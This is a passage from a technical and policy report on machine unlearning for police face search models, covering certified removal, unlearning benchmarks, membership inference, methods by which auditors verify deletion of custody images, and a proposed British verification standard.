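Here x stands for the parameters, g for the gradient on the remaining data, γ for the step size and λ for the strength of regularisation. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. The noise is drawn independently for each parameter. No step uses the forget set, so each step can only further obscure its remaining influence on the parameters, and after enough steps the model provably meets the required ε and δ. The supplier then trains the model normally for a while to recover accuracy.

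The method makes no assumption about the shape of the loss. Earlier certified methods for networks required a smooth loss, and most also needed a measure of its smoothness, which is impractical to calculate for modern networks. *SoK* (2026), an overview of the field, describes other approaches, including approximate Newton steps and noisy updates to only the most important parameters.

The drawback is the noise. With d parameters, each noisy step moves the model a distance of about σ√d, where σ is the size of the noise in each parameter. Koloskova and colleagues report a run with σ = 0.25 on a network of 20,000 parameters, so each step moved the model about 35, while the starting model's whole parameter vector could have a length of at most 20. With the same settings, a network of 20 million parameters would move about 1,100. In the reported run, regularisation also halved the parameters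 at every step, so after 30 steps the direct contribution of the old values had shrunk to about a billionth of its original size. Accuracy fell almost to zero before ordinary training restored it. The method still reached a given accuracy with 20 to 50% less computation than retraining, but the network was very small.

Dolgova and Stich found that the same method cut the accuracy of a larger image network from 88% to under 20%, and that it did not recover. They also give a general reason why this kind of certificate is limited, which is that its guarantee holds for any starting model, however the supplier obtained it. Suppose the procedure turned a trained model into an accurate unlearned one in 100 steps, and that retraining takes 10,000. The guarantee also covers random starting parameters, so 100 steps from there would have to give a similarly accurate model. That would be retraining in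 100 steps, which contradicts the assumption. A certificate that covers every starting point therefore cannot guarantee both good accuracy and far fewer steps than retraining. The argument applies to methods that fix the number of steps without regard to the starting model.

The remedy divides the parameters into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time, so each step disturbs the model less. Its guarantee covers only the two starting points that matter, the original model and the retrained model, rather than all possible ones. The noise then depends on the distance between those two, which is usually much smaller than the worst-case distance.

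The certificate is therefore valid only if the retrained model would have been within the stated distance, with a small allowance for failure. The supplier can measure that distance by retraining, which it wants to avoid, or estimate it, as Dolgova and Stich do. A court would then have to decide whether the estimate was reliable, which is a question of evidence that the mathematics does not settle.

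The original method adds the same amount of noise for one photograph as for a million, because it allows for the worst case. The conditional version needs more noise when the retrained model is further away, as it normally is for a larger forget set. The improvement is therefore likely to be greater for a single request such as Tarrant's than for the several million custody images that police may be holding unlawfully.

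## Experiments on whether unlearning removes what a model learned

Unlearning methods with proofs of removal still make large neural networks much less accurate, so most methods for these networks come without a proof. Researchers test the unproven methods by training a model, unlearning some of the data and looking for traces of it. On face data, the results depend heavily on what they measure, and some methods that did well on one measure failed badly on another.

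### The 2023 unlearning challenge

The largest experiment on face photographs was a public contest linked to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It ran from September to November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams. The organisers analysed the results in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024).

The competition's organizers trained a small image network to sort face photographs into ten age groups, which it did correctly for 96% of new photographs. The forget set, the photographs the network had to unlearn, was about 2% of the training set, or roughly 500 photographs. Each person's photographs were either all in the forget set or all outside it, as if a group of users had asked for deletion. An entry could use at most about a fifth of the time that retraining takes.

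To score an entry, the organisers ran it 512 times and compared the results with 512 models retrained without the forget set. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded how confident every model was in the correct age group. If unlearning had worked, the two groups of models would give similar confidences. A program then looked for the cut-off, or pair of cut-offs, that best separated the groups, and turned its errors into an estimate of ε, the number that limits how well any test can tell unlearned models from retrained ones:

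ε estimate = the larger of ln[(1 − δ − p) / q] and ln[(1 − δ − q) / p]

Here p is the share of unlearned models that the cut-off misclassifies as retrained, and q is the share of retrained models that it misclassifies as unlearned. If both are 10% and δ is negligible, the estimate is about 2.2. If both are 1%, it is about 4.6. A better test might separate the groups more cleanly, so the true ε can be higher than the estimate.

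Most leading entries deliberately damaged the model, then repaired it by training on the remaining photographs. One entry, which reset 99% of the weights in the network's main layers, had the best forgetting score but lost the most points for accuracy. Several entries beat the published methods, although the entrants had spent weeks improving this particular score.

The weakest method only continued training the model on the remaining photographs. Afterwards the model still classified 93.6% of the photographs it was meant to forget correctly, compared with 85.6% for retrained models. Triantafillou and colleagues found that methods with similar gaps could have very different forgetting scores, although researchers often use this accuracy gap as their only measure of forgetting.

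The results also varied between photographs. Only one of the leading entries had very few photographs with an estimated ε above 4. At ε = 4, a test with a 1% false alarm rate could detect a trace up to 55% of the time.

Testing on this scale takes far more computation than the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. The most careful version of the analysis drew 1,024 retrained models for each of 20 repetitions, or 20,480 in total. A developer could test a method once and then reuse it, but only if the result holds on new data. When the organisers moved the leading entries to a set of handwritten characters, some still did well, but light tuning produced no workable settings for one entry.

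### How membership inference works as a test

The contest's scoring is a form of membership inference. To check whether a supplier has unlearned Owen Tarrant's custody image, an expert trains two groups of reference models with the supplier's method. One group is trained on the image and then unlearns it, while the other is trained without it. The expert then compares how the models respond to the image to see which group the supplier's model resembles.

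Many researchers have used a test that needs less computation and applies one rule to every photograph. Suppose that models never trained on two photographs are 95% confident about the clear one and 30% confident about the blurred one. After unlearning, the supplier's model is 95% confident about the clear photograph and 60% confident about the blurred one. A single cut-off at 80% would flag the clear photograph, although the model retains nothing from it, and pass the blurred one, although the model does retain something. A test that compares each photograph with its own baseline would flag the blurred one, because 60% is twice the expected figure.

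*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on a language model and a classifier of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The per-example test easily distinguished many unlearned models from retrained ones, so earlier studies had overestimated how much privacy the methods gave. Some methods made certain forgotten examples harder to detect but made others easier to detect. Examples were also forgotten at different rates, and a simple attempt to choose a separate stopping point for each one did not solve the problem. The paper did not test face data, but the challenge analysis, which shares two authors with it, scored each photograph separately and found similar unevenness on faces.

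### Removing people from age and attribute models

*Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks* (Choi and Na, 2023) introduces two benchmarks in which the forget set consists of all the photographs of particular people. MUFAC contains family album photographs sorted into eight age groups, and MUCAC adapts CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as hair colour.

In October 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues removed between 5 and 50 people from models trained on MUFAC and two versions of CelebA, in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*. Their method adds a separate memory to the network, with one entry for each person that averages the features the network computes from that person's photographs. To forget someone, the program deletes their entry and briefly trains the network on the remaining data and one further photograph of the person.

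The table shows results for five people in MUFAC. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the model predicts age groups.

| Score on | Original model | Retrained model | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| the five forgotten people | 86.2 | 50.9 | 82.0 |
| people still in the training set | 89.0 | 90.3 | 90.1 |
| new people | 75.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

The membership test scored 0.52, where 0.5 means guessing and either 0 or 1 means perfect detection. It therefore found almost no sign of the five people's data. But the model still predicted their ages almost as well as before, and 31 points better than a model trained without their data. The challenge showed that a small gap does not prove that unlearning succeeded, but a gap of 31 points is strong evidence of a failure, which the membership test missed. Fan and colleagues limit their privacy conclusions to the test they ran, which did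 not include an attacker who knows how the memory works.

The average also hid traces in some older methods tested for comparison. One of them, SCRUB, scored 0.52 after removing ten people from CelebA. When the test was set to flag only 0.1% of photographs from outside the training set, it still flagged 6.3% of the forgotten ones. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, so 6.3% is roughly a dozen photographs and the percentage is imprecise.

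The new method ran up to 54.8 times faster than retraining, not counting the time needed to build the memory. A supplier would have to build the memory before the first deletion request, as with sharded training. In a face search model, each entry would be very close to a face template, so the supplier would have to store what is nearly a template of everyone in the training set to make the model forget any one of them.

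### Removing people from face search models

The models police use produce templates instead of age groups. In *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, Zakharov (2025) trained a face recognition network further on CelebA and then tried to remove ten people from it with several existing methods. One method, random labelling, trains the model to assign those people's photographs to randomly chosen people. Another, gradient ascent, reverses the training step for those photographs. Zakharov also developed a method that pushes apart the most similar templates of the same person.

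For the ten people, the table shows how often the model assigned a new photograph to the right person from the training set and how often the closest photograph in a gallery was of the same person. The last column gives the gallery result for other people, using a separate collection.

| Method | Forgotten people, assigned correctly | Forgotten people, found in gallery | Other people, found in gallery |
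|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| Random labelling | 0.0% | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 98.2% | 97.2% |
| Pushing templates apart | 1.3% | 65.9% | 97.3% |

Random labelling seems to have worked perfectly in the first column and not at all in the second. The first column depends on how templates line up with the vectors that represent each person during training, and random labelling changed only that alignment. Templates of the same person stayed as close together as before, so a gallery search still found them. Police never receive those vectors, so the first column is not evidence about the product they use.

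Pushing templates apart took 1,000 training steps on one graphics processor. When Zakharov added 75,000 other photographs to the gallery, the model still found the forgotten people 56% of the time. On a second collection with far more photographs of each person, it found forgotten people 52% of the time, but its rate for other people also fell, from 74% to 70%. Some people were much harder to forget than others, and the number of photographs did not explain the difference.

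Zakharov's main results do not include a comparison with a retrained model. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) show why that comparison matters in *Damnatio Memoriae*. They trained a model on web photographs of 100,000 people and tested it on 1,000 people who were not in the training data. At a threshold that wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of photographs of different people, the model still correctly matched 91% of pairs showing the same person. Retraining without someone's photographs therefore does not make that person unrecognisable.

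They then altered the model so that it would stop recognising those 1,000 people, and repeated the experiment with 5,000. One version used Zakharov's method. Another gave each photograph a fixed target direction, almost at right angles to all the others, and trained the model to move the photograph's template there. They used 80% of each person's photographs to alter the model and kept the rest to test whether the effect carried over to new pictures.

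| Result | Before | Templates pushed apart, 1,000 people | Templates pushed apart, 5,000 people | Fixed targets, 1,000 people | Fixed targets, 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of a forgotten person match each other | 91% | 13% | 12% | 11% | 4% |
| People in the training set found in a gallery search | 90% | 93% | 91% | 69% | 45% |
| Other people found in a gallery search | 74% | 65% | 58% | 55% | 30% |

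Fixed targets gave the strongest forgetting on the photographs used to alter the network, where no pairs matched. Recognition of everyone else became much worse on this network but declined much less on a larger one of a different design, which found 98% of people in the training set after forgetting 1,000 others. The alteration probably took at least as much computation as retraining, since it ran for 40 passes through the data, the same number as the original training.

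Öztürk and colleagues also retested two general methods. The first, from *CURE* (Shivam, Najafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), does not require the identity of the person in each photograph. After unlearning with this method, a gallery search found only 14% of people in the training set. The second, NegGrad+, worsens the model's performance on the forget set while maintaining it on the rest. It made the forgotten people easier to recognise, and matches between the photographs used for unlearning rose from 91% to nearly 100%. Both methods ran with a standard training budget instead of their developers' own settings, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

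### One photograph or one person

The goal of the age-model studies is to remove the influence of certain photographs, so that the model resembles one retrained without them. The face search studies are meant to make a person unrecognisable, which retraining does not do.

A police deletion duty corresponds to the first goal, because it requires police to destroy a record. Making the model unable to recognise Tarrant would go much further. The supplier would need several photographs of his face, taken on more than one occasion, so he would have to hand over more biometric data to limit its use. Police would also object, with some reason, to software that could not recognise him if he later committed a crime.

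The face search results therefore cannot show whether a supplier has complied with a deletion duty. A model may still recognise Tarrant after perfectly unlearning his photograph, or it may stop recognising him but still contain traces of the photograph.

The smallest forget set in the face studies described here was all the photographs of five people, so none of the studies tested removing just one photograph. One photograph among millions probably affects a model less than a person's whole collection does, which makes its effect easier to remove but also harder to test for.

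### Side effects on other people

Unlearning can harm people who never requested it, for example by making gallery searches less accurate. Zakharov and Öztürk and colleagues report the loss of accuracy as an overall figure, without a breakdown by ethnicity, sex or age. British police would need that breakdown, because their current software already makes more false matches for some groups.

Forgetting can also create false matches. At a threshold meant to match one in 10,000 pairs of different people, one method Öztürk and colleagues tried matched 26.5% of pairs of different forgotten people. The method pushed each template away from the person's average, which left many forgotten people's templates close to one another. Pushing the most similar templates apart gave a rate of 1.2%, still about 120 times the intended rate. Using fixed targets had almost no such effect. In a police search,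 such a false match could lead officers from one innocent person's photograph to another's.

The third harm is to privacy. Hayes and colleagues found that two leading unlearning methods made more than half of the remaining training examples easier to detect by membership inference. Öztürk and colleagues cite a later study by Tsiolakis and others with a similar finding for some methods. Neither result comes from a face recognition model. If the effect also occurs in such models, honouring Tarrant's request could make it easier to discover that police had once arrested somebody else.

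### Removed information that came back

Face models altered to forget people could recognise them again when their old photographs were combined. Öztürk and colleagues averaged the altered model's templates of photographs already known to show the same person, then compared the average with a new photograph. Averaging raised the share of matches from 1% to 27% for unlearning with fixed targets, and from 12% to 95% for a related method that treats each photograph as a separate person. An old police gallery records which photographs belong to whom, so altering the model achieves little unless police delete those records as well.

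The evidence on further training comes from image generators. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes work by George and others in which removed concepts reappeared after developers trained the generator on other material. Nobody has reported the same experiment on a face search model, although suppliers regularly update their products and could unknowingly bring back a removed trace.

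The only evidence on compression comes from language models. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper, *Catastrophic failure of LLM unlearning via quantization*. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each parameter with fewer digits, which could undo unlearning. If unlearning changes a parameter from 0.314 to 0.311, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.31 in both cases and the change disappears. Methods that make many tiny adjustments would be the most vulnerable. A supplier that compresses its model to run on a phone or camera would need to test the compressed version, since that is the one police use.

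In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and Ren similarly report that a stricter membership test on language models detected unlearned texts with very high confidence.

### Updates that reveal what was removed

Du, Wang and Ren also found that unlearning could expose the removed texts more than leaving them in place. One reason is that an observer can compare the model before and after the update, and whatever changed most is a clue to what the developer removed. According to Zheng and colleagues, earlier researchers used this comparison to work out whether a particular example had been removed and to infer its features and label.

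Retraining a model without the deleted records may not prevent someone from inferring what was deleted by comparing the old and new versions, because the missing records cause some of the difference between them. The risk is greater for police software than for an online service, where the developer can take the old version down at once. A police force may keep an earlier version installed, or preserve it in case a court asks how officers obtained a match.

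Zheng and colleagues removed a whole category, such as one digit, from models that recognise handwriting, clothing, house numbers or everyday objects. Using only the new model, they could infer which category was missing. They tested five unlearning methods, and some of their attacks needed only the model's answers to queries. These were not face models. A shipped face model has no categories, so the attacks would apply more directly to the supplier's training file.

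Face models can reveal the removal in another way. In experiments by Öztürk and colleagues, some methods lowered forgotten people's scores just enough to stop them matching, but not to the level of unrelated people. Only forgotten people produced these in-between scores, so someone could use them to link those people's photographs again. The alteration also changed everyone else's scores, so anyone who knew the usual pattern could tell that the supplier had altered the model, though not whom it had removed.

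### Single requests and mass deletion

The largest forget set in the face studies was 5,000 people, or 5% of the number in the training set. Fraser Sampson estimated that the national collection of custody images held "probably several million" unlawful photographs. If a supplier had trained on the whole collection, the forget set would be several times larger as a share of the training set and hundreds of times larger in number. Öztürk and colleagues leave open whether their methods would still work as the forget set grows towards half the training population. Fan and colleagues tested at most 50 people, and warn that removing many entries from the memory could affect the rest.

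Unlearning is also less attractive for a mass deletion. If a quarter of the photographs must be deleted, one retraining run on the rest takes about three quarters of the original computation and handles every request at once. Retraining to remove a single photograph takes almost as much computation as the original training, so the temptation to use an untested shortcut is much stronger.

The ordinary work of a police force falls between these extremes, with cases ending every day and deletion requests arriving steadily. The face experiments removed one group of people at once. They did not test whether errors build up over hundreds of updates, or whether a later update brings back people removed by an earlier one. They also used photographs of celebrities, families and people on the web, which differ from custody images in lighting, pose and quality. Many people have only one custody image.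 No published experiment has trained a face search model on custody images, unlearned some of them and compared the result with a model retrained without them.

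## Ways for an outsider to check that a model has unlearned

A supplier may tell police that it has deleted a photograph from its files and run an unlearning method on its face model. An outside auditor, such as an expert working for the Information Commissioner, then has to check this claim. The auditor cannot prove from the model's final parameters alone how the supplier produced them, and so needs other evidence. The choice of checks depends on how much access the supplier gives the auditor.

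| Access | What the auditor examines in a face model | Checks this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | templates or similarity scores for chosen photographs | planted markers, membership tests |
| Activations | the numbers each layer computes on the way to the template | comparison of the model's internal state before and after |
| Parameters | every value in the model | gradient measurements, reconstruction of training photographs |
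| Training process | logs, saved parameters and training data | replayed training, cryptographic proof |

Membership tests and before-and-after comparisons also require the photograph that police have a duty to destroy, because the auditor has to feed it into the model. Police would have to postpone destroying it until the audit was over, or let the auditor keep a sealed copy.

### Planted markers

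A data owner can alter some examples before training so that the model learns an unusual response to them. For instance, the owner might add a small pattern to a few pictures and give them all the same wrong label. After a deletion request, an auditor shows the model new pictures with the pattern. If the model still gives them that label, it has not unlearned the marked examples.

Checking for planted markers takes only a few queries, and the supplier need not know the markers are there. Suppose a model that still contains them gives the planted answer to 90% of marked queries, and a model that has unlearned them gives it to 10%. An auditor who sends five queries and goes by the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time in either direction, provided the answers are independent. Real error rates are less predictable. According to Xue and colleagues, they depend on the quality of the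 markers and the design of the model, and security tools that remove hidden triggers can erase the markers too.

Even a reliable marker test covers only the marked examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMS*, point out that approximate unlearning makes a model forget marked examples much faster than genuine ones, so the planted response can vanish while the genuine examples still influence the model. Markers are more informative about full retraining, which drops marked and genuine examples together. Wang and colleagues propose putting a secret mark, called a seed, in each genuine example without changing its label. The supplier must then add a second training task so that the model learns the seeds. A larger seed is easier to detect in the model but also easier to notice in the example.

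A marker must be added to a custody image before a supplier trains on it, so the method is useless for old photographs in existing models. Police could mark copies of old photographs before giving them to a supplier for a future model, leaving the originals unchanged as evidence. But one marked photograph of Owen Tarrant would be a weak signal, because the usual schemes need many marked examples.

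A police force could instead add invented people to each batch of images as markers. For a face model, it might label two different invented faces as one person, since a model trained on them should place their templates unusually close together. If the supplier later claimed to have retrained without the whole batch, the auditor could check whether the templates were still unusually close. This check would not show whether the supplier had removed Tarrant's photograph alone. Such markers might also reveal that a company had trained on images police had supplied only for testing.

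Some researchers have looked for checks that need no preparation. In *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024), a trusted third party receives the trained model, and the check is meant to keep working after the supplier trains the model further or removes some of its parameters. Xue and colleagues describe methods that try to reconstruct training examples from the parameters. A recognisable picture of Tarrant would be strong evidence that the model still held his photograph, though it would also be a new copy of his face. A failed reconstruction would prove little, because the attempt might have been too weak.

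### Membership tests

To run a good membership test, the auditor needs the photograph, access to the model's outputs and enough similar data to train reference models with and without the photograph. Preparation takes most of the time. In an experiment with small pictures, reported in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) spent almost six hours training 16 reference models, about 18 times as long as retraining the model once. Each test then took less than two seconds.

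An auditor can also test the supplier's unlearning method instead of one finished model. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, do this by repeating the following steps:

1. The auditor sets aside several batches of examples and chooses half of them at random.
2. The supplier's program trains a model on the chosen batches and the rest of the data, then unlearns the chosen batches.
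3. The auditor examines the resulting model and guesses which batches the program had used, abstaining on the doubtful ones.
4. After many runs, the auditor compares the number of correct guesses with the number expected from chance.

If the method truly removes the batches, the auditor can do no better than guessing. Better results give a minimum value for ε, the limit used in certified removal. Suppose there are M possible selections and the auditor tries to identify the right one. With δ set to zero, the chance of success can be at most:

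e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1)

The exponent is 2ε because the auditor compares two unlearned models, each of which may differ from a retrained model by a factor of e^ε. With two batches, one of which the program used, M is 2. If the auditor's true success rate were 95%, ε would have to be at least 1.47. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also allow for luck by setting in advance the chance of wrongly rejecting a valid claim.

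The tests covered several methods, using small images and Shakespeare's text. Methods with mathematical proofs produced very small minimum values, consistent with their guarantees. Methods without proofs often produced minimum values above 50 or 60, which put practically no limit on what a test could detect. Koloskova helped develop one of the methods that passed, but anyone can repeat the test with the published code.

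A high value disproves a claim of unlearning, but a low one may only mean that the auditor guessed poorly. The supplier has to provide its training and unlearning programs, and somebody has to pay for many complete runs. The procedure also removes whole batches, which must be large for the auditor to detect anything in the better methods. It can show that a supplier's method is bad, but not whether the supplier applied a good method to Tarrant's photograph.

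### Comparing the model before and after

An auditor with both the old and the new model can look for changes that affect the forgotten examples more than others. The simplest way is to compare the models' outputs, but the supplier controls those outputs if it runs the model itself.

Zhou and colleagues prepared models that gave the answers expected after unlearning, although the internal computation that had learned the examples was unchanged. They then ran three output checks on these models: accuracy on the examples to be forgotten, a membership test, and TAPE, which compares answers before and after unlearning. On average, the checks accepted 97.0% of the models as having unlearned when the request covered a whole category or person, and 97.7% when it covered individual examples. On FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs, the acceptance rates ranged from 94.2% to 99.6%.

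A more elaborate analysis of the same answers would not solve this problem, because nothing computed from identical answers can tell two models apart. There is also a strong temptation to prepare such a model instead of retraining, since preparing it took less than ten seconds and retraining took almost 20 minutes.

Zhou and colleagues therefore developed a check of the activations, which they call RUV. The auditor runs both models on the forgotten pictures and on an equal number of pictures that stayed in the training set. For each picture, RUV measures four changes:

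- which units in the network respond most strongly
- how far the picture's internal representation has moved
- whether its nearest neighbours among other pictures are still the same
- how closely it still resembles similar pictures

RUV subtracts the average change in the retained pictures from the average change in the forgotten ones to cancel out general changes to the model. It then shuffles the "forgotten" and "retained" labels 1,000 times to measure the differences that arise by chance. It accepts the supplier's claim only if at least two of the four changes exceed a limit that results from shuffled labels exceed about 5% of the time.

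When the request covered a whole category or person, RUV correctly judged 98.9% of genuine unlearning runs and rejected 99.5% of deceptive models. When the request covered individual examples, the figures were 94.9% and 99.8%. The figures for genuine runs combine exact and approximate unlearning. The table averages results for requests covering individual examples across three datasets and six unlearning methods, but the times come from one of the datasets and exclude preparation.

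| Check | Access needed | Genuine unlearning accepted | Deceptive models accepted | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on forgotten examples | outputs | 86% | 99% | 0.8 seconds |
| Membership test | outputs | 87% | 96% | 1.6 seconds |
| TAPE | outputs | 90% | 98% | 1.1 seconds |
| TruVRF, which measures gradients | parameters | 84% | 20% | 91 seconds |
| RUV | activations | 95% | 0.2% | 4.4 seconds |

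"Genuine" here means that the supplier ran an unlearning method, whether or not the method removed every trace. For example, RUV accepted 95% of the models unlearned with SCRUB, which alternates between worsening the model's performance on the forget set and restoring it on the rest. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found that methods of this type left strong traces, so a model could pass RUV and still fail a good membership test.

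RUV also often accepts incomplete unlearning. It did so 65% of the time when Zhou and colleagues removed only three quarters of the individual examples in a request. A police force that destroyed only three quarters of the photographs it was required to destroy would be in breach of its duty.

Small requests are even harder to check. Accuracy fell to 80.6% when the request covered 1% of the training set, or about 500 pictures. RUV, as published, could never confirm that a single photograph had been unlearned. With one forgotten and one retained picture, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so the true assignment cannot stand out from 95% of the shuffled ones. Using many retained pictures for comparison might solve this, but Zhou and colleagues did not report such a test.

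To check a single deletion, an auditor would need the supplier to expose the model's earlier layers as well as its templates. A face search model's template comes from the layer whose output is compared with each person's stored vector during training. In Zhou and colleagues' models, which sorted pictures into categories, a check of the corresponding layer was 99.1% accurate for whole categories but only 74.2% accurate for individual examples. Using the earlier layers raised accuracy for individual examples to 95.7%.

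RUV also assumes that the auditor has received the real models and that the software reports their activations faithfully. Police may still have the old version installed and could give the auditor a copy independently of the supplier. The auditor would still have to confirm separately that the new model is the one police use.

### Logged and replayed training

A supplier that retrains without a photograph can record every training step, including the parameters before and after it, the batch of photographs and the update rule. The auditor then repeats steps from the log and checks two conditions. In the notation that Xue and colleagues use, they are:

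‖w_t − g_t(w_(t−1), d_t)‖ ≤ tolerance

d_t ∩ D_f = ∅

An outsider can check a training log by recomputing each step from the previous parameters, the update rule and the batch. The result should match the logged parameters, apart from small rounding differences, and the batch should contain none of the forgotten photographs. If the log starts from new random parameters and every step passes both checks, the final model has been retrained without those photographs.

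The supplier must keep the log and give the auditor the training photographs, most of which show other people. A model with ten million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would require about 4 terabytes. Replaying all the steps would take as much computation as the retraining.

Replaying a random sample of training steps takes less compute than replaying them all, but it can miss a single photograph. Suppose training goes through the data 20 times and the log misstates the 20 steps that used Tarrant's photograph. An auditor who replays 1% of the steps at random has an 18% chance of hitting one of them, and would need to replay about 14% for a 95% chance. Suliman and colleagues' measurements of rounding differences suggest that a strict tolerance should expose a swapped batch once the auditor replays it. The auditor must also search for near-copies,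 because a cropped version of the photograph would not match the original file.

### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the log. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the code. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry would mean altering all the later ones too. If the supplier gave the latest hash to a regulator at the time of training, the regulator could use it to detect later changes to those entries.

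Xue and colleagues describe two ways to prove that the supplier carried out the logged computation. Weng and others run sharded training inside a protected part of an Intel processor, which shields the data and the log from tampering, but the auditor has to trust the hardware. Eisenhofer and others use SNARKs, short mathematical proofs that let someone check a computation without repeating it, and have tested this on simple statistical models and neural networks.

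Both approaches require the supplier to build the system in advance, and Xue and colleagues consider the computation they add a serious obstacle to practical use. Someone can check a SNARK proof without the model's parameters or other people's photographs. If the system is sound, producing a valid proof of a false statement should be practically impossible.

The proof applies only to the computation it describes. It can establish that a particular program trained a model on a listed set of files and that a given file was not on the list, but it cannot show that police installed that model, that nobody trained another one elsewhere, or that the list contained no second photograph of Tarrant. A proof that the supplier correctly ran an unproven unlearning method would not show that the method worked.

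### What the person in the photograph can check

Tarrant could not carry out any of these checks today. He did not control the photograph before training, so he could not have marked it. Police do not let the public query their face search software. Even with access, Wang and colleagues note, an ordinary user would find a membership test difficult because it requires imitating the supplier's training and collecting suitable test data. Tarrant would also need the exact photograph, which he would have to request from police before they deleted it.

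*Really Unlearned?* (2024) describes a check for people who can query a model, either alone or through a third party. The check assumes that they know the model's architecture and have prepared suitable examples in advance. Someone under arrest meets neither condition. It also assumes that the supplier knows who made each request and may try to evade the check with less work than unlearning would take. An independent auditor can make evasion harder by testing many photographs without revealing which ones matter.

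If the supplier had published a cryptographic proof, Tarrant could verify it himself with free software and the hash of his photograph. That is the only check he could realistically do alone. Without a proof, he can ask police whether his photograph ever went into a training set. If it never did, a reliable lineage record could settle the matter immediately, but he would need a regulator to inspect the record.

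### How often a regulator should inspect

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model inspection as a game between a regulator and a company that has received deletion requests. The company chooses ε, and a lower, stricter value makes its model less accurate. The regulator chooses m, the number of inspections, each of which costs c. If any inspection finds a trace, the company pays a fine p and must unlearn properly. Neither side knows the other's choice in advance. The chance of detection is:

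1 − e^(−mε)

The regulator values fine income, low inspection costs and thorough unlearning. Since the company cannot see the number of inspections before it chooses ε, the regulator's best choice is the number at which one more inspection would cost as much as it brings in:

m = (1/ε) × ln(pε/c)

If ε is below c/p, the regulator does not inspect. The table shows the results of these formulas for a fine 20 times the cost of one inspection.

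| Company's ε | Regulator's best number of inspections | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 98% |

Lin and colleagues model inspection as a game between a regulator and a company. They prove that the game has exactly one stable outcome, in which the regulator always does some inspecting and the company never ignores deletion requests completely. The regulator inspects most when unlearning is fairly thorough but imperfect, because obvious failures take few inspections to find. Higher fines make unlearning more thorough, but each increase has less effect than the one before.

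As the share of deleted data grows, the company loses more accuracy by unlearning, so it unlearns less thoroughly. If fines are low, the regulator should inspect more as this share grows. If fines are high, it should increase inspections up to a point and then reduce them, because failures become easier to detect. In a simulation with a fine of 20 times the inspection cost, inspections peaked when 4.5% of the data had to be removed. Lin and colleagues suggest that this could explain why China has reduced some audits while several European countries have increased theirs, but the comparison is only qualitative.

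A mass deletion of unlawful custody images would probably remove far more than 4.5% of a training set built from the national collection. In that case, the inspection model would justify fewer inspections only if the regulator could impose a heavy fine. Existing sanctions for keeping custody images too long are weak, which favours more inspections as deletions increase.

For a single photograph, the formulas lead to almost no inspections. As the deleted share approaches zero, the company's ε approaches c/p and the regulator's m approaches zero. This result follows from treating lost accuracy as the company's only reason to avoid unlearning. Retraining also takes computation, which gives the company a much stronger reason to skip the work, and the regulator more reason to inspect, than the formulas reflect.

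Lin and colleagues also assume that every inspection uses the best possible test and that the results are independent, though repeated tests of one model may be wrong in the same way. Their main analysis leaves out false alarms, which matter because a single positive result leads to a fine. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate, a company that had properly retrained its model would have a 30% chance of failing at least one of seven independent tests. Their experiment used a model with only 7,850 parameters, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, so the turning points in the simulation do not show what the right numbers would be for a face model.

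Under the analysis's assumptions, the regulator always gets a better overall result by announcing the number of inspections in advance, because the company reacts to the announcement. But a regulator that cares mainly about costs and fine income will announce fewer inspections, and the company will then unlearn less thoroughly. Announcing the number improves compliance only if the regulator gives enough weight to thorough unlearning.

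## A verification standard modelled on police deletion duties

No British rule yet specifies what the supplier of a face model must prove after police delete a photograph, so auditors have no rule to check suppliers against. Parliament could write one by adapting parts of the existing deletion duties and adding a requirement to prove deletion, which those duties lack. The table lists eight requirements for such a standard, each with a past failure it would address.

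| Requirement | Past failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | 11 of 17 inspected forces reviewed custody images only when somebody asked |
| Lineage record | 373,000 fingerprint records had no link to an arrest, nine times the forecast |
| List of copies and derived models | laboratories kept profiles in batch files after the national database had deleted them |
| Deadline | the High Court allowed "months, not years", and the government's review took more than four years |
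| Measured test against a retrained model | the main evidence that 7,753,000 DNA samples were destroyed was the government's own count |
| Check on retained data | the faulty run of January 2021 deleted records of 112,697 people by mistake |
| Overseer with access | a commissioner who relied on police figures missed about 1,800 counter-terrorism cases |
| Sanction | a force that keeps a custody image too long loses nothing |

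### Finding the record and everything made from it

A police decision to drop the case against Owen Tarrant should start the duty for every model trained on his photograph, without a request from him. The message that deletes the file from the police database should also go to the supplier. Police would first have to link custody images to case outcomes, so the earliest burden of the standard would fall on them. The ICO's *Disposal and deletion*, a checklist for organisations in general, includes automatic purging as an option. Under the checklist, staff should also report a failure to delete on schedule as an incident, which would create a record of missed triggers.

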